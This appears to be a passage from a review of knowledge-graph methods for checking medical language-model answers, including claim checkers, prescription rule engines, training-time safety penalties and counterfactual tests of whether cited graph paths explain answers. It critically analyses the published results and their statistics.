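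Zhou and colleagues nevertheless got useful scores from the UMLS. Alber's team may have used a different part of it, and they looked for a match to the claim itself, while FAITH also accepts an indirect path and gives it a lower score. Indirect paths cover more claims, but they are weaker evidence that a particular claim is true.

Alber and colleagues also found that embedding models handled negative relations badly, so they added a separate step to recognise statements such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". Without it, a checker could match that statement to a triple about what aspirin treats and give the wrong result.

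They also ran some comparisons under idealised conditions, taking harmless statements directly from the graph and creating "harmful" ones by shuffling its triples. This avoids the problem of missing facts, because the graph contains every statement that counts as harmless. But a shuffled triple may be absurd rather than dangerous, or true by chance. Such tests give little evidence of how the check would handle a correct statement about a rare disease.

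### Letting a model judge and revise the claims

A checker can also run before the model answers. In *KGARevion* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes triples relevant to a question, filters them, and answers from those that remain. For a multiple-choice question, the model proposes triples for each option separately, so that it doesn't write more about the options it has the most information on.

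The filter uses a trained language model to judge triples instead of looking them up in the graph. Su and colleagues first use a method called TransE to represent PrimeKG's nodes and relations as embeddings, lists of numbers chosen so that the subject's plus the relation's roughly equals the object's. They then train a language model to read a triple along with these embeddings and answer "True" or "False". The trained model can accept a plausible triple that the graph lacks, which reduces the problem of missing facts. But it can also accept a false one, and a reader who wants to know why it accepted a triple may find no fact in the graph to inspect.

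If either term in a triple has no match in the graph, the filter keeps the triple as "incomplete knowledge". A triple with an invented drug name would therefore pass. So would a false statement about a real drug if it used a brand name that the program failed to link to the graph.

When the filter rejects triples, the model rewrites them and the filter judges them again, for up to a set number of rounds. The table gives simple averages over seven sets of multiple-choice questions, calculated from Su and colleagues' results.

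| Llama-3.1-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 51.9% |
| With its own triples, unfiltered | 49.4% |
| With filtered triples | 52.7% |
| With filtering and one round of revision | 58.3% |
| With up to two rounds | 56.1% |
| With up to three rounds | 57.9% |

Having the model propose triples without checking them made its performance slightly worse, and filtering them returned it to about its original level. Most of the gain came with revision. Some of that gain may come from the graph, since the filter selects which triples the model must rewrite, and some may come from giving the model another chance to produce relevant facts. A test in which the model revised randomly chosen triples would separate the two effects.

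Su and colleagues found that the system worked about as well with a much smaller graph, which they take as evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that the graph contributes little. The gain was smaller with a stronger model, falling from 7 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B to 2 per cent with GPT-4-Turbo, though GPT-4-Turbo gained 4.6 per cent on a newer set of questions about African healthcare.

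Su and colleagues report that KGARevion, with one round of revision, scores 61.8 per cent on MedQA and 73.4 per cent on the medical part of MMLU. Both figures are higher than the scores for either KGARevion or ReGraM in the earlier comparison. Differences in prompts or settings could explain the gap.

Lee and colleagues use a similar loop in ReGraM. When the model rewrites a rejected triple, it may use only terms already in the input, so it can't correct an error if doing so requires a new term.

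### Checking discharge summaries against one patient's record

A discharge summary tells the next doctor what happened to a patient in hospital. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, check such summaries against a graph built from that patient's own record, including diagnoses, drugs, test results and radiology reports. For each sentence, a program retrieves the 20 most relevant nodes and their neighbours. A language model compares the sentence with this evidence and assigns one of four grades:

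| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The record states it | The summary and the record give the same diagnosis |
| E2 | The record supports it indirectly | "Has diabetes", for a patient on long-term metformin |
| E3 | The record has no support for it | An appendectomy that appears nowhere |
| E4 | The record contradicts it | "Aspirin 325 mg" when the record has 81 mg |

Missing support and contradiction get separate grades, so a hospital can treat them differently. A program rejects inconsistent output, such as an E4 grade with no conflicting evidence, and asks the model to try again. After three failed attempts, it keeps the last result and logs the problem. Because a language model assigns the grades, the checker can miss a contradiction that is plainly in the record.

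Ye and colleagues tested the system on 1,103 sentences about 50 patients. Another model had rewritten sentences to introduce errors, at a default rate of 40 per cent. Ye and colleagues consider contradictions the most dangerous class. A version of Qwen3-14B that they trained for the task detected contradictions with 90.9 per cent recall and 76.5 per cent precision. Its recall was 43.0 per cent before training.

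They credit the graph with much of the system's advantage over ordinary text retrieval, which had an F1 score of 0.639. But the text-retrieval test used a different model, Qwen3-Plus, to judge the sentences. When the graph system also used Qwen3-Plus, it scored 0.658 on unsupported and contradicted sentences together, only about two points higher. Most of the remaining advantage therefore seems to come from the choice and training of the judging model.

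The checker was much worse at naming the type of error than at noticing that a sentence was wrong. Its F1 score was 0.594 for medication errors, 0.278 for wrong diagnoses, 0.154 for reversed negations and 0.111 for invented facts. It may therefore correctly flag a sentence for a doctor but mislabel the error.

The poor score for invented facts matters most when the checker is used on real text. Ye and colleagues ran it on 154 sentences that Meditron-7B, a medical language model, had written about 25 patients. It flagged 45 sentences (29 per cent), 38 of them as invented facts. No doctor reviewed the flags, so the 29 per cent cannot be taken as Meditron-7B's error rate.

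In one false alarm from the main test, for example, a sentence correctly stated that a patient had received intravenous fluids for dehydration. The checker flagged it as unsupported because the hospital had not entered the treatment as a procedure, although the discharge instructions implied it. Even one patient's record is too incomplete for a missing entry to prove that something did not happen.

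This kind of check also cannot find what a summary leaves out. If a summary fails to mention that a patient takes warfarin, every sentence in it can still pass. Ye and colleagues cite a study by Asgari's team in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences in a test of clinical summaries written by language models. The study found a rate of 1.47 per cent for invented or unfaithful content and 3.45 per cent for omissions.

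### What the flags mean for clinicians' workload

A checker's value in practice depends on how common harmful answers are. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful, and a checker flags 90 per cent of the harmful answers and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 45 harmful answers and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so about a third of the 140 flags clinicians receive are correct. The checker misses the other five harmful answers.

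The same checker looks very different when harmful answers are more or less common:

| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 260 | 180 | 69% | 20 |
| 50 | 140 | 45 | 32% | 5 |
| 10 | 108 | 9 | 8% | 1 |

As the model makes fewer errors, the number of flags falls slowly, but the share of flags that are correct falls quickly. Precision measured on a test full of deliberate errors therefore cannot be used to predict precision on a ward.

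The discharge-summary checker shows how large the difference can be. If 40 per cent of the test sentences contained contradictions, its published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 19 per cent of the others. At Asgari's error rate of 1.47 per cent, it would flag nearly 200 of every 1,000 sentences, and about 13 of those flags would be right. The share of contradictions in the test may have been lower, because only some sentences were suitable for rewriting. If that share was 20 per cent, the checker would flag about 82 sentences in every 1,000, still with about 13 right.

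The test had about 22 sentences per patient, so a doctor would see between one and a half and four false alarms in each summary, and there would be about one real error for every three summaries. This estimate is rough because real errors differ from the ones a model inserted for the test, but it is closer to what a doctor would experience than the precision of 76.5 per cent.

Whether the checker saves time depends on what clinicians did before. If reviewing an answer takes three minutes, the 140 flagged answers in the first example take seven hours, nearly five of them spent on false alarms, and all 1,000 answers would take 50 hours. The checker therefore saves 43 hours for a team that used to review every answer, but adds seven for a team that reviewed none. The unflagged answers are also safer than the full set, since only five of the 860 are harmful, or 0.6 per cent, compared with 5 per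 cent of all 1,000.

Reducing false alarms cuts clinicians' workload the most. If the checker wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless answers instead of 10, clinicians would receive 64 flags, 70 per cent of them correct. A rate that low is difficult to achieve with long answers, because one wrongly flagged claim causes the whole answer to be flagged. If each answer contained ten claims and the checker wrongly flagged 2 per cent of correct claims, about 18 per cent of entirely correct answers would be flagged, assuming the errors were independent.

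Ye and colleagues suggest sending contradictions to a clinician immediately and queuing unsupported statements for later review. This fits the evidence on missing facts, since a contradiction at least points to a particular entry that a clinician can look up. But people may still stop taking flags seriously. If clinicians in the first example dismissed one correct flag in five, 14 harmful answers would get through instead of five.

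## Enforcing medical and scientific rules with deterministic checks

An answer can pass every fact check and still recommend something a hospital forbids. Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, a fact that pharmacologists can test. The rule "Do not approve fluconazole for a patient on warfarin without monitoring" depends on that fact, but also on a judgement about how much bleeding risk is acceptable, so a hospital may change the rule even if the pharmacology stays the same. To enforce the rule, a developer has to specify when it applies, what exceptions it has, and what happens when a prescription breaks it.

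A deterministic check always produces the same verdict from the same rule, graph and patient data. This makes verdicts easy to reproduce and trace, but a badly written rule also produces the same wrong verdict every time.

### Reasoners, shapes, queries and the program that acts

An ontology reasoner is a program that works out what follows from an ontology's definitions. If a hospital writes a rule for azole antifungals, the reasoner extends it to fluconazole. It can also find contradictions, such as a node classed as both a drug and a disease when the ontology excludes this. But reasoners usually make the open-world assumption. If the ontology requires every patient to have a weight and one record lacks it, the reasoner infers that the weight exists but hasn't been entered. This inference is valid, but it doesn't help a pharmacist who needs the weight to calculate a dose.

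SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, suits that problem better. A developer writes a shape, which is a set of conditions that certain nodes in the graph must meet, and a validator tests each node and reports any failures. Purohit, Chudasama and colleagues, in *VISE*, apply SHACL to a graph of lung cancer patients. In plain words, a shape based on their examples could read:

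```
Every lung cancer patient must have:
    exactly 1 gender
    exactly 1 age
    at least 1 treatment
    not (EGFR result = positive and drug = nivolumab)
```

A patient with no recorded age fails this shape, but one with no recorded EGFR result passes, even if the tumour carries the mutation. Adding "exactly 1 EGFR result" would close this gap, because a patient with no recorded result would then fail.

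A database query does the searching, for example for an enzyme that connects two drugs. Another program then uses the result to allow the prescription, hold it or send it to a person. The warfarin rule could look like this:

```
when a doctor prescribes drug B for patient p:
    result = NO_ALERT
    if p has no up-to-date medicine list:
        result = ASK_FOR_DATA
    for each drug A that p takes now:
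        if A or B has no matching node in the graph:
            result = ASK_FOR_DATA
        else if there is an enzyme E such that
                B inhibits E, and E metabolises A,
                and A can cause bleeding:
            if p has a clotting test booked within 5 days:
                record "interaction, monitoring in place"
            else:
                hold the prescription
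                show a pharmacist the path B, E, A, bleeding
                result = HELD
                stop
    return result
```

The five-day limit is invented, and a pharmacist would need to set the limit for a real rule. Most of the program handles missing data and the exception for monitoring, not the pharmacology. NO_ALERT means only that the prescription did not trigger this rule. A doctor could easily read it as "safe", so the wording on the screen matters.

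### Auditing hospital prescriptions

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PharmGraph-Auditor, a system that uses such queries to check prescriptions before a pharmacist approves them. Its knowledge base has two parts. A relational database, which stores data in tables, holds numerical conditions, such as a lower dose for patients with poor kidney function. A graph holds relations that a program follows step by step, for example from a drug to its ingredients and then to a class of substances the patient is allergic to. Zhu and colleagues chose this division because tables are faster for searching numerical ranges and graphs are faster for following long chains of links. The knowledge base stores every fact with the passage of text it came from.

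An audit has four steps:

1. A language model reads the prescription and the patient's details and lists the checks to run, such as dose and contraindications.
2. A program turns each check into a database query, using fixed rules.
3. For checks with numerical conditions, a program selects the rule that fits the patient most closely. It first looks for an exact match, such as age 65 with a certain level of kidney function. If there is none, it tries a broader rule, such as "any renal impairment", and finally the standard adult dose.
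4. A language model writes a report from the selected evidence, links each finding to its source, and lists any patient data that a rule requires but the record lacks.

The first and last steps are not deterministic. If the model leaves a check off its list, no query runs, and the report may not show the omission. A fixed list of checks for every drug would remove this risk with little effort. The model could also misstate the evidence in its report, though a pharmacist can compare each finding with the source text.

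The main test applied five types of check (indication, dose, contraindications, special populations and interactions) to each of 100 real inpatient records, for a total of 500 checks. A senior pharmacist reviewed the prescriptions first from memory, then again with facts from the system's knowledge base. The 37 problems found in the second review served as the reference. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

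| | Alerts | Correct alerts | False alarms | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 17 | 0 | 20 |
| Hospital's existing rule system | 48 | 25 | 23 | 12 |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 35 | 26 | 9 | 11 |

PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the existing system, which doctors and pharmacists had maintained by hand for over 20 years. Its main improvement was in false alarms, which fell from 23 to nine. Both comparisons are rough because they are based on only 37 problems from one hospital.

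Zhu and colleagues also emphasise that the system found more problems than an experienced pharmacist, but the pharmacist worked from memory, and pharmacists can normally look things up. The reference standard also favours the system, because one person created it using the system's own knowledge base. If a fact is missing from the knowledge base, both the system and the reference standard may miss the problem. Such gaps are likely, because in a separate test the team's extraction method found between 85 and 86 per cent of the 3,874 facts that an expert had extracted from 100 documents, depending on the language model.

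Adding a language model most clearly improved checks on special populations, such as frail patients or those with kidney disease. The old system found none of the true problems in these groups, while the new one found most. Zhu and colleagues explain that details about these patients often appear only in clinical notes and laboratory reports, which fixed rules over database fields cannot use. The language model therefore helps most by supplying the patient facts that the rules need.

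The system was weakest at checking indications, with a precision of 46 per cent. It often flagged saline because no listed indication matched the patient's diagnosis. The system applied the rule as written, but the rule made no exception for routine hospital uses of saline, such as dissolving drugs and flushing lines.

In another test, PharmGraph-Auditor checked over 1,000 faulty prescriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written, each to violate a statement in a drug's package insert. It found 95 per cent of the errors, while a model that received the whole package insert found 76 per cent and raised more false alarms. This supports selecting the relevant rule for each patient. On real prescriptions, PharmGraph-Auditor found only 70 per cent of the errors, probably because an error written to contradict a package insert is easier to find than one that depends on details scattered through a patient's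 record.

### Penalising violations, then correcting the answer

Rules can also influence a model while it writes. *MedRule-KG* (Su, 2026) does this for early drug discovery and adds a hard check at the end. The system uses a small graph of compounds, enzymes and risks, with three families of rules. One marks two drugs as incompatible if the first inhibits an enzyme that metabolises the second, as in the warfarin example. Another covers broader conflicts in how the body processes two drugs, and a third covers drugs that share a known toxic effect, such as a dangerous change in heart rhythm.

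The system's objective is to find the answer *y* with the highest value of:

*log p(y | x, K) − Σ λᵢ vᵢ(y)*

Here *x* is the question, *K* is the knowledge from the graph, and *p* is the model's probability for the answer. The term *vᵢ(y)* is 1 if the answer breaks rule *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *λᵢ* is the penalty for breaking that rule.

Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.80 and "flag for monitoring" 0.10, and approving would break one rule. Their log probabilities are −0.22 and −2.30. With a penalty of 1.5, "approve" scores −1.72 and still wins. With a penalty of 3, it scores −3.22 and loses. A finite penalty therefore cannot guarantee that a violation is excluded, because a sufficiently confident model can outweigh it. Su also multiplies each penalty by the confidence in the underlying fact. If that confidence were 0.5, the penalty of 3 would fall to 1.5 and "approve"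 would win again.

A program cannot score every possible answer, so MedRule-KG adjusts the probability of each token as the model writes:

*p′(yₜ) ∝ p(yₜ) exp(−Σ λᵢ (1 − gᵢ))*

The value *gᵢ* measures, from 0 to 1, how well the text so far complies with rule *i*. If "approve" and "flag" were single tokens and the only options, a penalty of 3 would reduce the probability of "approve" to about 28 per cent after rescaling. Restricted decoding would instead set a forbidden token's probability to zero.

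The hard check comes after generation, when a program matches the drug and enzyme names to the graph and tests every rule. If a rule fails, the program looks for the smallest edit that makes all the rules pass, such as reclassifying a recommendation as unsafe or adding a warning. Su reports that this takes under five milliseconds.

The test has 90 tasks, each about a pair of compounds, their enzymes and their toxic effects. The baseline model reasons step by step without the graph.

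| | Correct answers | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the graph | 69 of 90 | 21 |
| With facts from the graph | 81 of 90 | 12 |
| With facts and the hard check | 90 of 90 | 0 |

There are zero violations because the program edits each answer until it passes. This confirms that the code works, but bad rules would produce the same result. The perfect accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. If edits that satisfy the rules also make every answer match the reference, the reference answers probably follow from the same rules. In that case, a program could solve all 90 tasks by applying the rules directly, without a language model.

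Su gives a confidence interval of 100 to 100 per cent for this accuracy. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which resamples the results, and because all 90 answers were correct, every resample is also 100 per cent correct. The Wilson method, which the paper uses elsewhere, gives a lower limit of about 96 per cent. Even that limit applies only to similar tasks. The test has no ambiguous drug names, missing patient data or unanticipated rules, and no mathematical tasks despite the paper's title. The abstract reports an 83.2 per cent reduction in violations, which matches neither the fall from 21 to 12 nor the fall from 21 to zero.

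Giving the model the facts without correcting its answers (the middle row) reduced violations by 43 per cent, but 12 remained. Loosening the final check to tolerate minor violations brought the violation rate back up to about 8 per cent.

Su also removed up to 30 per cent of the graph's triples and reports that the check still let no invalid answer through. This can be true only for violations that can be detected from the remaining triples.

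### Using the rules only in training

VISE, the part of TrustKG that predicts missing links, applies exact checks at an earlier stage. A program first searches the lung cancer graph for patterns. One pattern is that patients with stage IV cancer who receive immunotherapy usually take nivolumab. The program uses each pattern to predict missing links, and a SHACL validator tests these predictions against four constraints on which drugs suit which mutations.

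On the largest graph, the stage IV pattern produced 50 valid predictions and 40 invalid ones. Another pattern had a confidence score of 0.97, the highest of the four that Purohit and colleagues list, but all ten of its predictions were invalid. So a pattern can fit the data well and still lead to predictions that contradict a guideline, which is a good reason to check predictions before adding them to a graph.

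VISE then adds the results of these checks to the graph. A patient who fails the nivolumab check gets a link to "NoNivolumab", and an embedding model trains on the rewritten graph to predict whether each patient's cancer will relapse. The table shows how often two such models ranked the correct answer first on the largest graph.

| Graph used for training | TransH | RotatE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.2% | 69.6% |
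| Positive and negative findings made explicit | 88.2% | 86.4% |
| Original plus all predictions from patterns | 59.6% | 71.4% |
| Original plus only the valid predictions | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| VISE | 86.8% | 88.7% |

Most of the gain came from making negative findings explicit, such as recording "EGFR negative" as its own relation, which didn't use the SHACL check. Adding only the valid predictions to the original graph hardly changed RotatE's accuracy and lowered TransH's.

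The sizes of the three test graphs also raise doubts about these scores. The larger two have exactly seven and eleven times as many triples as the smallest (1,871, 13,097 and 20,581), and the numbers of entities are consistent with someone having copied the same 29 patients six and ten times. If so, a random split would put copies of the same patient in both the training and the test data, and a model could score well by recognising them. Chudasama and colleagues report the same best scores for TrustKG, on a graph they describe as synthetic.

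The constraints also can't block a wrong final prediction, because they concern drugs and the model predicts relapse. If developers used the same method to recommend drugs, they would need to run the validator again on the recommendations.

An inconsistency between the two papers shows how much a check depends on the wording of its rule. Purohit and colleagues state that EGFR-negative patients should not take afatinib, a drug that targets EGFR. An example in the TrustKG paper seems to reverse this and withhold afatinib from patients with the mutation. This is probably a slip in the text, but if someone encoded the rule that way, the validator would reject the drug for the patients most likely to benefit.

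Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RES-MR*, also put safety into training. Their model recommends a complete set of drugs for a hospital patient and explains its choices. It first learns from explanations that GPT-5 wrote, using facts from PrimeKG and the drugs that doctors prescribed. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's recommendations and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score has the form:

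*reward = (1 − ρ) × benefit − ρ × risk*

The benefit depends on how closely the recommendation matches the doctors' prescriptions and the drugs indicated for the patient. The risk depends on the share of drug pairs that interact and on how far the drugs exceed a limit set for that patient. The weight *ρ* balances the two.

A program sets the patient's personal limit using the drugs they took before. It scores each drug by its similarity to drugs the patient should avoid, and sets the limit at the 90th percentile of these scores. Patients who have needed riskier treatment therefore get a higher limit, but so do patients whose earlier doctors prescribed carelessly.

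The table gives results for MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records. Overlap is the number of drugs in both the recommendation and the real prescription, divided by the number in either.

| | Overlap with doctors' prescriptions | Drug pairs that interact |
|---|---|---|
| RES-MR | 0.280 | 10.3% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 0.267 | 15.1% |
| Without facts from the graph | 0.224 | 16.3% |
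| MoleRec, an earlier system | 0.245 | 10.4% |

Reinforcement learning cut interactions by about a third without reducing the overlap. RES-MR's recommendations match the doctors' choices more closely than MoleRec's do, but its interaction rate is almost the same. Patients in this collection received about 15 drugs per admission. Fifteen drugs make 105 pairs, so an interaction rate of 10.3 per cent would mean about 11 interacting pairs in a typical recommendation.

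Many of those pairs may be harmless or manageable. Wang and colleagues count every interaction in the DrugBank database equally, and they do not report the interaction rate of the doctors' own prescriptions, the natural comparison. When they made the penalties very large, the overlap collapsed because the model avoided prescribing. Training can reduce risky combinations, but a hospital that wants to stop a particular one still needs a check on the finished recommendation.

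### Stopping a counselling chatbot

C-Mind, a counselling chatbot, separates language from rules in the same way. Yesil Science's *Clinical knowledge graphs tame rogue therapy chatbots* (2026) summarises the primary study, a medRxiv preprint by Tao, Fenn and colleagues. A graph of clinical guidance determines what kind of care the conversation should follow, and a language model writes the replies. In dangerous situations, the system can halt the model.

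According to that summary, the system directed 99.1 per cent of 117 written cases to care that fits the guidelines. It recognised all 18 high-risk cases and halted the model in 16 of them. In 277 attempts to mislead it, the system detected 96.7 per cent of crises and correctly passed 95.4 per cent of the rest. The model gave unrequested clinical monologues in every turn without the graph and in 9 per cent of turns with it.

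A halt is a hard constraint only after the system has recognised the danger, and recognising danger in a person's own words is much harder than matching two drug names. The reported repeatability of 99.1 per cent also suggests that some part of the process is not deterministic. Yesil Science notes that the study relied on simulated patients and prepared cases, but concludes that safety comes from constraints and not from larger models. Comparing a model with and without a graph cannot establish that, because the comparison does not test a larger model.

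### How violations get past a perfect rule engine

Even if the program that applies the rules never makes a mistake, it depends on everything that comes before it. Suppose a hospital has encoded 90 per cent of the relevant rules, entity linking matches 95 per cent of drugs correctly, and the system extracts 95 per cent of patient facts correctly. If these failures are independent, the share of violations that the engine catches is:

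*0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.812*

So it misses nearly one violation in five. If the failures are not independent, it could catch anywhere from 80 per cent of violations, when no violation is affected by more than one failure, to 90 per cent, when the failures overlap as much as possible. They probably overlap, because a rare drug is more likely to lack both a rule and a good match in the graph.

The warfarin rule can fail in more ways, because the program must match two drugs and the graph must contain three correct triples. The last row below also accounts for staff dismissing some correct alerts.

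| What must go right | Violations stopped |
|---|---|
| Rule encoded (90%), one drug matched (95%), patient facts correct (95%) | 81% |
| The same, with two drugs to match | 77% |
| Three triples also correct, at 95% each | 66% |
| Staff also act on four out of five correct alerts | 53% |

These probabilities are invented, though they roughly resemble the error rates of real graphs and extraction systems. They are useful mainly for deciding what to improve. In the first row, without any change to the rule engine, encoding the missing rules would raise the share to 90 per cent, while perfect entity linking would raise it only to 85.5 per cent.

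Errors also produce false alarms. If the system takes warfarin from an old medicine list after the patient has stopped taking it, a correct rule raises an alert because its input is wrong. A hospital should therefore measure the whole process on real prescriptions, as Zhu and colleagues did. A test that starts with the correct drug names and patient facts measures only how the rules are applied, which is the step least likely to fail.

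### Conflicts, exceptions and overrides

Rules that make sense separately can conflict. Zhu and colleagues describe a woman who takes abemaciclib for metastatic breast cancer and rifampin for tuberculosis. Rifampin increases the activity of the enzyme that breaks down abemaciclib, so the cancer drug may not work properly. A rule against the combination would conflict with the rules that call for treating both diseases. A program that tries to satisfy all of these rules, as MedRule-KG's final check does, might find no acceptable answer.

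Developers can settle some conflicts in advance. PharmGraph-Auditor applies the rule that fits the patient most closely, which works well when one rule is a special case of another. This approach gives no clear answer when a frail patient with kidney disease matches one rule for frailty and another for kidney function. The program could choose the lower dose, though too low a dose of an antibiotic can also do harm. Penalties can settle a conflict too, but then the numerical weights determine which rule is overridden, and a doctor may not realise there was a conflict. For the woman with two diseases, it is safer to show a pharmacist both rules and the reasons for them.

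Unlike a conflict, a justified exception is something everyone can agree on beforehand. The warfarin rule has an exception for monitoring, and the rule about indications should have one for saline used as a solvent. Each exception makes a rule more useful but needs its own data. For example, the program can apply the monitoring exception only if it can find the booked clotting test.

A program's response to a rule violation should depend on how often an exception could be reasonable. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is usually fatal when injected into the spinal fluid, so a program can block that order without offering an override. If a doctor orders warfarin with fluconazole, the program should hold the order but let a pharmacist release it. For a minor interaction, a note in the record may be enough.

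When people get too many needless alerts, they start to dismiss them without reading, which researchers call alert fatigue. PharmGraph-Auditor's reduction in false alarms could therefore matter more than the single extra problem it found. Suppose pharmacists dismissed 30 per cent of the old system's correct alerts, because nearly half of its alerts were false, but only 10 per cent of the new system's. They would then act on about 18 of the 37 problems with the old system and 23 with the new one. Zhu and colleagues measured precision but not how pharmacists responded, so the effect on fatigue remains a reasonable guess.

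Overrides can also help developers improve the rules if the program records a short reason for each one. If pharmacists dismiss every saline alert with "used as solvent", someone should add that exception to the rule. A pharmacist has to review a sample of the cases to tell whether a rule with a high override rate is bad, because tired staff also dismiss good alerts. An override should expire when its reason no longer holds. If a doctor approves fluconazole because a clotting test is booked, the program should raise the alert again if the patient misses the test.

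## Testing whether the displayed path explains the answer

When the warfarin rule puts a prescription on hold, the program shows the pharmacist the path that triggered the hold. A language model can display the same path beside the same warning even if it drew the interaction from its training data and then selected triples to match.

Checking a model's citations doesn't show whether the model used them to reach its answer. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) had six models answer questions from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph of general facts, and list the triples they had used. Canedo measured how many of the listed triples matched the supplied ones and called this "evidence faithfulness", but it measures traceability, because a model that recalls an answer and then copies out a matching triple gets a perfect score. When the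 models had to list their evidence before answering, this score rose by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score for the answers fell by 0.021.

To find out what determined an answer, a tester has to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes too.

### Changing the graph while the question stays the same

Take the question "Which liver enzyme does fluconazole inhibit that also breaks down warfarin?" The test has five steps:

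1. Ask the question with the intact facts, and record the answer and the displayed path.
2. Remove a link that the answer needs, and ask again.
3. Restore the link, replace the supported answer with another of the same type, and ask again.
4. Restore the original facts, add plausible but irrelevant ones, and ask again.
5. Compare the four answers and the four displayed paths.

| Facts given to the model | Answer based on the graph | Answer from parametric knowledge |
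|---|---|---|
| Intact | CYP2C9 | CYP2C9 |
| "Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" removed | Not enough evidence | CYP2C9 |
| CYP2C9 replaced with CYP2D6 in both triples | CYP2D6 | CYP2C9 |
| Enzymes that break down other drugs added | CYP2C9 | CYP2C9 |

The two columns differ only for the removal and the replacement. Adding distractors tests whether irrelevant facts mislead the model, which matters for accuracy but gives little evidence about where a correct answer came from.

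Testers can also compare the displayed path before and after removing a triple. If the model still cites "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" after that triple is removed, it wrote the citation from memory. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test on money-laundering alerts. Ordinary retrieval scored 0.57 for adjusting its explanations when evidence was removed, and a system that checked its explanations against such changes scored 0.76.

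The wording, answer options and instructions must stay the same throughout. The instructions should also tell the model to use only the supplied facts and to decline if they are insufficient. Without that requirement, a model that answers "CYP2C9" after the link is removed hasn't violated its instructions, though its answer still shows that it could answer without it.

A tester can edit the text that the model receives, which tests the model alone, or the graph itself, which tests the whole system. After an edit to the graph, the retrieval program may fetch different triples, so a changed answer could come from either the retrieval program or the model. In medicine, the tester should make these edits in a separate copy, since the replacement step deliberately creates false triples.

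Replacing answers automatically often fails. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) describes a program that swaps names in ordinary text passages for others of the same type, and only 56.7 per cent of its attempts succeeded. The questions for which the swap works may be simpler than those for which it fails.

Developers can also test individual answers by removing parts of the path. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) describes a system that removes single nodes, single links or longer sections of a path to find which parts influence an answer most. The path from fluconazole to bleeding has four nodes and three links, so removing each one separately takes seven more calls to the model.

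*When to Trust* (2026) uses a different procedure. It leaves the retrieved material unchanged but prompts the model to assume that its previous answer was wrong because that material was poor. The method is meant to calibrate confidence, and a changed answer may only reflect the suggestion in the prompt.

### What an unchanged answer means

Suppose a system answers 180 questions correctly. A tester removes one supporting link for each question, and 140 answers stay the same. The other 40, or 22 per cent, change, which shows that they depended on the link. With 180 questions, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

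Some of those 40 changes may have nothing to do with the link, because any edit alters the model's input and some models answer the same question differently on different runs. The tester should therefore also remove an irrelevant triple from each set of facts. If that changes nine answers, only about 31 of the 40 changes (17 per cent of the 180 answers) go beyond what any deletion would cause.

The 140 unchanged answers are harder to interpret, since the model may have used the link while it was there, or guessed from the remaining facts. The replacement test helps to sort them. If 90 of the 140 answers switch to the replacement, the graph can evidently override what the model learned in training on those questions, and only 50 answers stay the same after both changes.

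Alternative paths also make the test results harder to interpret. Suppose the graph contains a direct link, "fluconazole interacts with warfarin", as well as the path through CYP2C9, and the doctor asks whether the two drugs are safe together. If the tester removes "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9", a model that relies entirely on the graph can still use the direct link to warn the doctor. If the tester removes only the direct link, the model can still use the path through CYP2C9. The warning disappears only when the tester removes both. Testing one link at a time would therefore suggest that the model doesn't need the graph, even though it needs at least one of the two paths to give the warning.

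A tester should search for every path up to a set length that supports the answer. Removing every combination of *k* separate paths takes 2ᵏ − 1 runs, or 31 for five paths. Removing each path alone and then all of them together takes only six. If the answer changes only when all the paths are removed, it depended on the graph, but the test does not show that the displayed path explains it.

### Five versions of the same graph

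*GRACE* applies this procedure to 4,028 questions. It starts with LC-QuAD 2.0, a collection of questions paired with database queries. It runs the queries on Wikidata to get each answer and its supporting path, extracts the surrounding part of the graph, and makes four altered versions. It drops about a third of the 6,046 candidate questions because at least one version failed its checks. The remaining questions give 20,140 question-graph pairs.

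Each question has four answer options, which stay in the same order: the true answer, the replacement, another wrong answer and "Insufficient information to answer". One question asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The table gives the expected answer in each state and the percentage accuracy of three systems. The first always retrieves facts from the graph. The second, RAPTOR, organises material into layers of summaries. The third, in the style of FAICO, selects connected parts of a graph.

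| State of the graph | Expected answer | Always retrieve | RAPTOR | FAICO-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact path from Paris through France to the euro | Euro | 60.9 | 62.2 | 31.3 |
| One link in the path removed | Insufficient information | 54.6 | 52.6 | 69.9 |
| Similar answers added, such as the franc as a former currency | Euro | 59.3 | 56.3 | 31.6 |
| Highly connected nodes added, such as the EU | Euro | 59.9 | 55.9 | 31.3 |
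| Euro replaced with French franc | French franc | 42.4 | 40.5 | 19.7 |

A model with perfect parametric knowledge that ignored the graph would score 100 per cent in the intact state and both distractor states, and zero in the other two states. A model that always declined to answer would score 100 per cent on severed paths and zero elsewhere. The FAICO-style system tends towards the second pattern, so its high score on severed paths does not show that it reads graphs well.

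The system that always retrieves scored 42.4 per cent when the graph supported a false answer. That was 18.5 points lower than with the intact graph, so the graph evidently changed many answers. But guessing among four options would give only 25 per cent, which suggests that the model often relied on its parametric knowledge instead. Distractors hardly affected this system but lowered RAPTOR's score by about six points.

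The same experiments exposed a weakness in programs that decide whether to retrieve from the question alone. The question is identical in all five states, so these programs make the same choice in each. One version skipped retrieval for 68 per cent of questions, and accuracy on replaced answers fell from 42.4 to 32.7 per cent.

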